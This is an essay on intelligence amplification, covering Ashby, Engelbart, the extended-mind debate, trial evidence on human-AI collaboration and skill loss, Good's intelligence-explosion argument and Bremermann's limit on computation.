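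Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do much militarily significant thinking alone by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". He and Ashby therefore disagreed mainly about what to build first.

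### Engelbart's trained person

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart began by observing that educated people are already augmented. Someone with a normal brain but no experience of modern life couldn't drive through traffic or borrow a library book. Engelbart attributed the difference to language, methods of working, artifacts such as pencils and computers, and training in using all three. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained.

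A change to one part can spread through the rest. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage of an earlier draft. Besides saving typing, it would let a writer put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which might help the writer keep track of a more complicated argument. To show the opposite effect, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing became slow, large and imprecise, and he wondered how much careful argument a civilisation would have produced with such pencils. The experiment shows that bad tools discourage writing, but his larger hypothesis, that the tools people write with shape how they think, would need much more evidence.

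Colleagues joked that Douglas Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He rejected it at first because he wanted to match people's existing intelligence to their problems rather than make them more intelligent. He later accepted the term provided it applied to the whole system: "What possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system." The human (H) keeps the same native intelligence, and the language, artifacts, methods and training (LAM/T) are the amplifier.

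Engelbart therefore kept Ashby's phrase but changed its meaning. Ashby located the extra intelligence in a machine that selects, and its user needed no training and didn't have to be present when the answer arrived. Engelbart thought intelligence came from organising parts so that they achieve more together than separately, and one of those parts was a person who had learned to work in a new way. He also assumed that somebody would have to decide on the solution to a complex problem, so the system's main job was to help that person understand the problem. Ashby's amplifier didn't have to do this, because people could use an economic policy it found without knowing why it worked.

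### Is the tool part of the mind?

Philosophers have since disagreed about whether a tool can be part of its user's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that it can, using the example of two people going to a museum. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. On this view, a good enough tool makes its user more intelligent, and testing the user without it would leave out part of their mind.

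Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close connection between two things doesn't make them one thing. The metal strip in a thermostat bends in response to the air in the room, but the bending doesn't extend into the air. On their view, Otto's notebook is useful to him but isn't part of his mind.

The worry that tools replace thought goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the inventor of writing presents it to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory. The king replies that people will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memories, and so will seem wise without being wise. Someone who agrees with him will say that an amplifier gives its user more answers but that any growth in intelligence happens outside the user, and will want to test the user without the amplifier.

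It is doubtful that a chatbot meets Clark and Chalmers's own conditions for being part of its user's mind. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, and it contains things he accepted when he wrote them down. A chatbot gives answers its user has never considered. A user who checks each answer doesn't trust the chatbot as Otto trusts his notebook. One who accepts every answer has stopped selecting, and Ashby measured intelligence entirely by selection. In both cases the chatbot seems more like a colleague than part of the user's memory.

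But Engelbart's framework shows that the king's test cannot take away all of a person's tools. An examiner who removes the computer usually leaves the pencil, the decimal system and the English language, and a person without those would do badly at long division. "Unaided" always means without some particular tool, so the result matters most when people may have to manage without that tool.

Since each view recommends a different test, it helps to keep the results of the tests apart.

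### Working with the machine

Most trials compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 such comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better by 0.53 of a standard deviation on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which would put a typical person with AI ahead of about 70 per cent of people without it. AI agents did almost all the searching, reading and extraction of figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain unnoticed errors.

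The gains can be larger on open-ended work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business and write back with a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83, which shrank the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14.

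The pattern is similar in more routine work. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour with an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 per cent or more, while the most experienced hardly improved.

In this respect AI works like a crane, not a radio amplifier. If it multiplied its users' ability, as an amplifier multiplies a signal, the people who were best without it would gain most. A crane does nearly all the lifting itself, so strong and weak drivers are almost equally useful. When AI closes three-quarters of a performance gap, it is most likely supplying much of what the weaker group lacked.

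On some open-ended tasks, AI widens the gap between users instead. In a field experiment that Cruces and colleagues also describe, Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI assistant. Their revenues and profits didn't change significantly on average, but those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Everyone in the Argentine task answered the same email, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, and AI may help less with those decisions.

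### Better than either alone?

Outperforming people who have no AI is a low standard if the AI alone would have done even better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared combinations of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on generative AI. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

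The average combines two opposite effects. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from a single experiment show how this can happen. The last column shows the best that a perfect selector could do if the person and the AI make their mistakes independently.

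| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | One or both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Both pairs had plenty of right answers to choose from. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person checked the machine's answer and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The bird-watchers got most of the possible benefit, while the readers of hotel reviews would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

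The type of task also mattered. Combinations did 0.27 of a standard deviation worse than the better partner alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 results, that gain could easily be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues thought creative work might suit combinations because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the machine.

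They hoped that generative AI would do better, but so far it hasn't. Their 2026 analysis includes 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The combinations did relatively better when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task, as Licklider had recommended. That comparison wasn't randomized, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

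Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that people working with an AI could outperform both people alone and the AI alone. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o got 71 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B got 39 per cent. Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and they did better than GPT-4o alone. Even Llama raised it by 16 points, and people improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself.

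Conversation seems to have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people with no advice.

Riedl and Weidmann also measured how well each person worked with AI. This ability correlated only moderately with solo ability (at most 0.64), and it was greater in people whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had and lacked. That fits Engelbart's inclusion of training, although the study doesn't show that the skill can be taught.

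The stronger the model, the less a person can add. Suppose an AI system answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, and its user, who gets 55 per cent right, answers one question in ten alone and leaves the rest to the system. Together they will get 91 per cent right. To do better than the system alone, the user has to find the one answer in twenty that is wrong and know the right answer.

### When the help stops

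*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized online trials of how people perform after AI assistance is taken away. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent.

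That comparison was unfair. It counted only people who had solved at least three of the first 12 problems, and anyone in the AI group could have a chatbot solve them. The rule excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers used a test that everyone took without help to decide whom to include, and the difference shrank to six points. The third trial used reading comprehension and found a difference of 13 points. People who had lost the AI were also more likely to skip questions, though in the second trial this difference could have been due to chance.

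*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the version with hints raised them by 127 per cent. Both groups then sat an exam without either tool. Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that using AI saved the 52 developers no significant time, and that those who handed the work over to it scored lowest on the quiz afterwards.

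Other trials found either no harm or a benefit. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), people studied a new topic with or without AI before an exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a similar trial with undergraduates, who also wrote an essay under supervision. In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked participants to explain what had caused the business problem.

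| Task with AI | People in trial | Unaided result, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions (second trial) | 585 | 71% right against 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% right against 89% |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | about 1,000 | exam scores 17% lower |
| School mathematics, hints | same trial | no detectable difference |
| Learning a programming library | 52 | quiz scores 17% lower |
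| Studying a new topic | 572 | no overall difference |
| Studying a new topic and writing an essay | 211 | test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Business problem, less educated people | 1,174 | 0.17 standard deviations higher |
| Business problem, more educated people | same trial | no detectable difference |

The losses are mostly on exercises with one right answer, and the gains are on more open-ended work. But the tests also differed, so this pattern doesn't show that open-ended work is safe. In the fractions trial, people were tested on new problems, which they could solve only if they had the skill. In the Argentine follow-up, participants answered questions about the same business, so they could do well by remembering what the assistant had said. Fan's review also includes an essay-writing trial in which ChatGPT improved the essays of 117 people but not their knowledge.

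How people use AI may matter more than the task. In the second fractions trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains, while the gains faded for students who had it write for them. But these people chose how to use it, and the keener ones may have chosen hints. The school mathematics trial is better evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got hints. Fan describes another trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy themselves while an AI coach commented on their attempts. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation.

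Most of these trials tested people within minutes or days. Contractor and Reyes still found a gain after a week, but a smaller one. After 45 days, the longest delay in Fan's review, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied traditionally. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18 per cent and cut their homework time by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 per cent.

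There is much less evidence about people who already have a skill. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have lost some of their skill. But nobody assigned the AI at random, and other things may have changed at the clinics over the same period.

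### Where the crane driver has it easier

Someone who thinks of the tool as part of the mind can accept all these losses. On this view, a doctor who finds fewer growths with the AI switched off is like Otto without his notebook, and the remedy is to leave the AI on. Many people have forgotten how to do long division, but they rarely suffer for it because their phones have calculators.

This reply works well for calculators, which almost never make mistakes. It is weaker when the user has to check the machine's work. A crane driver doesn't need strong arms to see that a container is on the wrong ship, but checking a diagnosis or an argument often takes the same knowledge as producing one. If doctors gradually stop noticing growths for themselves, they will also stop noticing the ones the AI misses, so the loss will affect their work even when they are using the AI.

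Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that working well alone and working well with AI are at least partly separate abilities, since some people did poorly alone but well with AI. A manager can often tell that an expert is bluffing without being able to do the expert's job. When a program like Lean checks the work, the user only needs to know enough to confirm that it checked the right statement. Without such a program, people who let an amplifier do all their thinking may become worse at using it.

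## How far could amplification go?

Ashby proposed his amplifier for hard problems of every kind, but he doubted that any intelligence could be good at everything. One of his aphorisms, published by the Cybernetics Society, reads "Is there a general intelligence? A universal weapon is as likely."

A torpedo is an excellent weapon against a ship but useless against a swarm of locusts. Ashby thought that brains were similar, and that what is wise in one environment is foolish in the opposite one. For example, he advised against hiring an Englishman who had driven on the left for thirty years as the American president's driver.

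The aphorism is compatible with the amplifier paper, despite the apparent contradiction, if we separate the method of trial and error from the settings it produces. The method can adapt a machine to many surroundings, but the settings it finds in one may fail in another, as the homeostat's did when Ashby removed the glass fibre.

### Eight ways to hide gold

David Wolpert and William Macready formalized a version of Ashby's suspicion in 1997 with their *no-free-lunch theorem*. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, as long as the methods never test the same candidate twice.

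A small case with three drawers shows why. Each drawer either contains a gold coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Two searchers, Ann and Bob, may each open two drawers, and both start with drawer 1. Ann then opens drawer 2 if she found gold and drawer 3 if she didn't, while Bob does the reverse.

| Drawers with gold | Ann's coins | Bob's coins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
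| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Neither rule is better overall. Whatever a searcher finds in the first drawer, half of the remaining arrangements have gold in drawer 2 and half have it in drawer 3. The contents of the first drawer therefore give no information about the others, so a cleverer rule can't use them to improve the search.

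Now suppose people who hide gold never leave an empty drawer between two full ones. That rules out only one arrangement, gold in drawers 1 and 3, but it lowers Ann's total to 7 and Bob's to 6. Ann's rule is now better because it fits how people hide gold.

The real world has many facts like this. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all possible problems have no pattern. A row of 100 drawers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but fewer than 2⁸⁰ descriptions are shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one arrangement in a million can be described in under 80 bits. Scientists can describe the motions of the planets in a few lines, so the problems they work on are clearly not drawn at random from all possible problems.

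Ashby could have given the same reply. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he wrote that a regulator with fixed capacity that faces too much variety can succeed only if it discovers a constraint. The theorem rules out a method that works well whatever the world is like, but it leaves open how many of this world's problems a single method could handle.

### Universal or specialised?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a definition of general intelligence in 2007 that builds the reply into a formula. They define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score an agent π like this:

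Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Ann beats Bob on this measure if the program for tidy rows of gold is shorter than the one for rows with gaps.

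Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The score also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the same simple agent can score near the top or the bottom of the scale if the language is unusual enough. So the formula makes "general" precise only after someone has decided which environments are simple.

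François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, thinks that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised. In 2019 he pointed to a puzzle in which people connect dots on a page with a single path. They are very good at finding a short path, but when asked for a long one, they do worse than a trivial rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. Human brains evolved for getting to places, which didn't require finding the longest path.

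Chollet also objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, since a developer can raise performance by adding training data. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to reach its level at chess, and a grandmaster plays a tiny fraction of that. On Chollet's measure, the grandmaster may therefore be more intelligent, even while losing to AlphaZero.

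Legg and Hutter measure intelligence across all computable environments, each given a weight, while Chollet measures it over a stated range of tasks. This difference matters less for amplification than it first appears, because an amplifier has to work on the problems people actually have, which all arise on Earth.

Current language models are far broader than anything Ashby could test. A single model can write a proof, repair a program, coach a volunteer in empathy and advise a shopkeeper, which refutes the idea that each kind of problem needs its own machine. This breadth is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the texts the model learned from describe one world and share a lot of structure. Chollet could answer that the model is broad because its training covered all those fields. In 2019 he published a set of coloured-grid puzzles to test systems on rules they hadn't seen,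 and language models at first solved almost none. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent within the contest's spending limit and 88 per cent with far more computing. So some of the breadth extends to unfamiliar tasks, though o3 had trained on public examples of the puzzles.

Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, tried to use Ashby's own law to prove that such systems must stay narrow. He argued that a system with a single layer of learning can't have enough variety for human life. He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each storing 4.6 bits, or about 24 distinguishable states, and multiplied the number of synapses by the number of states to get 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states for the whole brain. But English has about 2 × 10¹⁸ sentences of the form adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun. People can tell such sentences apart, so Nikolić concluded that the brain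 must have a further level of adaptation, and that AI would need one too.

The calculation adds numbers that it should multiply, as with the dials of the bicycle lock. The number of combinations is 24 multiplied by itself 10¹⁴ times. Telling 2 × 10¹⁸ sentences apart takes only 61 bits, so the law of requisite variety is no obstacle here.

### Regulators that make regulators

An amplifier could fall short in breadth. It could also fall short if people used it to build a better one and the gains ran out.

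Ashby saw no reason for regulation to stop at two levels. In his example of the air-conditioned rooms, the machines regulate the rooms and the mechanics regulate the machines. He added a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy and so could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level. If one doctor can look after 500 mechanics, and each mechanic 100 rooms, the doctor's work keeps 50,000 rooms comfortable.

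But the doctor in this chain doesn't make the mechanics more skilful, and more skilful mechanics wouldn't improve the doctor. Unlimited amplification would require each level to make something more capable than itself, and Ashby's biological example comes closer to this. Genes build a brain that can do more than the genes could have specified, and he asked whether that brain could then make a regulator "of much more than human capacity".

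Ashby also considered how such a chain could begin if only a regulator can make a regulator. He answered that the first one needs no designer, because natural selection has favoured whatever can regulate for as long as there has been life.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated ones. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann had already asked whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. He began with the reason for thinking it can't. To build machine Y, machine X seems to need a complete description of Y, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. X would then have to be more complicated than Y, and each generation would be simpler than the last, which isn't what happens in living things.

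Von Neumann resolved this with an imaginary machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts, of which about a dozen kinds would be enough. It has three components:

- A is a constructor. Given a description of any machine, it collects parts and builds that machine.
- B is a copier. Given a description, it makes a second copy.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine, and releases it.

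He then gave the combination A + B + C a description of A + B + C. The combination builds another A + B + C and gives it the same description, so the offspring can reproduce as well. This is not circular, because the description only has to cover the three components, which exist before anybody writes it.

The description can also include an extra device, F. The machine will then make copies of itself that carry F. If a copying error changes the part of the description that covers F, the offspring still reproduces but has a different device. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation that isn't lethal.

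Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". He admitted that nobody had properly defined complication, so the threshold is an informed conjecture.

The result removes an objection to repeated amplification, but it doesn't explain where the improvements would come from. Von Neumann stressed that when constructor A builds something larger than itself, somebody has to give it a correspondingly larger description. The constructor doesn't improve the design. In living things, better descriptions come from mutation, and the environment rejects the bad ones. To build better machines on purpose, a machine has to find the better descriptions itself.

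### Good's argument, step by step

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do exactly that. His argument takes one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
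3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses people, so it needs another premise about how people would build one. I. J. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost". He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody would build a machine as intelligent as a man when there is an easier way to make human brains.

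Good's estimate of double the cost was optimistic, at least for chess. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played at the level of a club amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later, examining positions millions of times as fast. But chess programs kept improving after they reached the champion's standard, which supports Good's more basic point that human ability isn't a natural stopping place.

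Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage in which he said so.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, but step 3 is weaker. If a machine designs better than any person, it can design better machines than people can, but not necessarily a machine better than itself. Step 3 holds only if a better design exists and a machine at this level can find it.

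Step 4 requires even more, because improvements can continue forever without adding up to much. Suppose a first redesign gains 10 units on some agreed measure, and each unit gained lets the machine gain r more in the next round. If r is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total never exceeds 50. If r is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total passes 1,000 in the twenty-sixth round. Turing's small and large atomic piles differ in the same way.

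Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more of it. Good assumes the answer when he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine r, which could also change from round to round, perhaps starting high and falling as the easy improvements run out.

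### What each round has to find out

Ashby's rule of 1961, that nobody selects better than chance without information, applies to every round. Let W again be some fact about the world, and let M₁, M₂, M₃ be successive machines, each designed by the one before. If none of them observes anything after M₁, then

I(W; M₃) ≤ I(W; M₂) ≤ I(W; M₁)

If each machine in a series designs the next without any information from outside, the series can't gain information about the world, because each machine can at best pass on all it has. Even after a thousand redesigns, the latest machine will have no more information about which drug cures a disease than the first did.

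The later machines could still get much better at computing what their information implies, so a sealed explosion is conceivable in mathematics and in parts of computer science, such as the search for faster algorithms, but not in medicine or economics.

Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the law of requisite variety. They divide a system into a core that stays the same and a periphery that changes with its surroundings. In an animal, for example, DNA stays fixed during its life while the connections in its brain change. As the surroundings become more varied, a fixed core eventually can't match them, so further growth in intelligence has to rely on the periphery. Their argument is about the structure of systems, and their examples illustrate it but don't test it.

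A machine that does observe the world has to wait for results. Suppose a research project spends four-fifths of its time on thinking and one-fifth on experiments that can't run any faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast. A better thinker could gain more than that by choosing experiments that rule out more possibilities, just as halving finds an atom in 243 questions. But some experiments, such as a trial of whether a treatment prevents dementia, take years no matter how well designed they are.

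### Chollet's objections

In 2017 Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is specialised because a brain works only as part of a body and a culture, and he doubted that a human brain would do well in an octopus's body. He also made three arguments that bear directly on repeated amplification.

His first argument is that billions of intelligent people have lived, and none of them has designed anything more intelligent than themselves. If a mind at the human level could do this alone, it should have happened by now. That is good evidence about individuals, but Good's argument doesn't depend on one mind working alone, because a machine that can be copied can form a group from the start. Large groups of people have built machines that beat them at chess, and a group of AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof.

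Chollet's second argument is that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. He concludes that a cleverer brain wouldn't help much, because civilisation determines how fast we progress. Engelbart would have agreed about where the intelligence lies. But language models learn from those books and use those tools, so they begin with much of what civilisation offers. They still can't directly speed up work that depends on other people, such as getting a hospital to run a trial.

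Chollet's third argument is the strongest. Science already improves itself, since its discoveries lead to better instruments and computers for making further discoveries, but its progress hasn't exploded. He estimates that progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because each field gets harder as people use up the easy results.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the returns on a given effort fall steadily. Density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring. If AI can do the research, the number of researchers will depend on how many chips there are rather than how many people train as engineers, and the research itself produces better chips. Chollet's evidence shows that r is well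 below 1 when people do the research, but we can't infer from it what r will be when AI running on the resulting chips does the research.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Measurements of this loop exist, though the systems have changed faster than anybody has measured them.

The most direct case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has a language model propose changes to a program, runs each version, and keeps the best ones to build on. It sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so a model improved the production of its successors. The overall gain was small because most of the training time went on other things.

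Most evidence concerns programming, which is a large part of AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, but the developers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. This error is a reason to be cautious about a survey from later in 2025, in which Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated their own productivity gain at 50 per cent.

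METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less time, which could easily be chance. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because many developers wouldn't submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. Stronger tools have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its present size.

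Making programming much faster would speed up research by less. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the team finishes in 55 per cent of the time, or about 1.8 times as fast. The other half of the work, deciding what to try and waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. The most dramatic gains have come in mathematics, partly because it has no training runs to wait for.

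None of these studies measures r. They compare research with and without AI at one moment, but an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes research easier by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A lasting rise in the rate of progress with the number of chips and people held fixed would be evidence that it does, but companies have been increasing both.

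### Bremermann's limit

If r did stay above 1, physics would eventually stop the growth. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass.

The derivation needs two famous equations. A computer has to represent bits by physical differences, which Bremermann took to be differences of energy. By Einstein's E = mc², one gram contains 9 × 10¹³ joules in all, about as much as a 21-kiloton bomb releases. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in the form Bremermann used, telling two energies apart within a time Δt requires them to differ by at least h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In one second the smallest usable difference is therefore 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. Dividing the gram's energy by that gives

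9 × 10¹³ ÷ 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁷

A single marker with 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ energy levels would carry only 157 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. The best arrangement divides the energy among 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ markers, each carrying one bit by being either on or off. Bremermann rounded the total up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives a more careful calculation for a one-kilogram computer, which could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, or four times mc²/h. The two calculations agree on the order of magnitude, but a machine near either limit would have to turn its whole mass into usable energy, and nobody knows how to build one.

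### Searches that nobody can ever run

Bremermann applied his limit to the largest computer he could reasonably imagine, one with the mass of the Earth running for the age of the Earth. It could process about 10⁹³ bits, slightly less than 2³⁰⁹. If testing a candidate takes at least one bit of processing, a problem with 309 independent yes-or-no choices has too many candidates for it to test one by one.

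Many ordinary problems are larger than that. A picture of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Ashby's economy with 1,000 settings has 10²⁰⁰⁰ lists of policies, and the Earth-sized computer would have tried fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰⁰ of them. Such problems are usually called *transcomputable*. *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* dates Ashby's first use of the idea in control theory to 1964.

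Ashby wrote a paper on the limit's consequences, which Conant later reprinted. Ashby also applied the limit in his journal. According to a 1966 summary on the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Bremermann's limit* page, nobody can study an arbitrary relation "of cylindrance higher than 270". Cylindrance is roughly the number of variables that must be considered together. For example, if a light comes on whenever an odd number of three switches are up, looking at any two switches gives no clue about the light, so the switches' relation to the light can't be studied in smaller pieces.

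The only complete description of 270 switches with arbitrary wiring is a table with an entry for each of the 2²⁷⁰ combinations of switch positions, about 2 × 10⁸¹ entries. Bremermann's figure for the Earth is half a trillion times that number, but using it would raise Ashby's limit only from 270 switches to 308.

The limit rules out the study of arbitrary relations, meaning those with no pattern. If the rule for 270 switches is still that the light comes on when an odd number of them are on, one sentence describes it and a child can apply it. The relations with no pattern are also the ones that make the no-free-lunch theorem true.

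In a 1965 summary, Ashby wrote that any selection of one from more than about 10^(10⁴⁷) possibilities is physically impossible. But selecting one from that many takes about 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits, which a single gram could process at Bremermann's rate in under two seconds, so the claim sets a limit only if a mass and a time are specified. It does show how little Bremermann's limit restricts a machine that can search by repeatedly halving the possibilities.

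Bremermann concluded that computers were already about as fast as they would ever be for problems that grow exponentially, and that researchers should look for refinements and tricks. He had tried evolution on a computer himself, and it got stuck whenever progress required two changes at once.

### Room above the human brain

Bremermann's limit gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level, because people can't search exhaustively either. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* notes that existing computers come nowhere near the limit. Brains are also far below it. Nikolić's figures are 10¹⁴ synapses and 4.6 bits for each. On the generous assumption that every synapse passes on its full 4.6 bits 100 times a second, a 1,400-gram brain processes about 3 × 10¹³ bits per second per gram. Bremermann's limit is about 6 × 10³³ times higher.

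Exhaustive search would gain almost nothing from that factor, since it would cover only about 112 more yes-or-no choices. A machine that learns where to look could use the extra capacity to run more simulated experiments, remember more of what it has read, and follow up thousands of ideas at once. The resulting gain in intelligence depends on the problem, but nothing in the physics implies that such gains end at the human brain, which is constrained by having to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Good noted in his article that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and added that some whales might be ultraintelligent.
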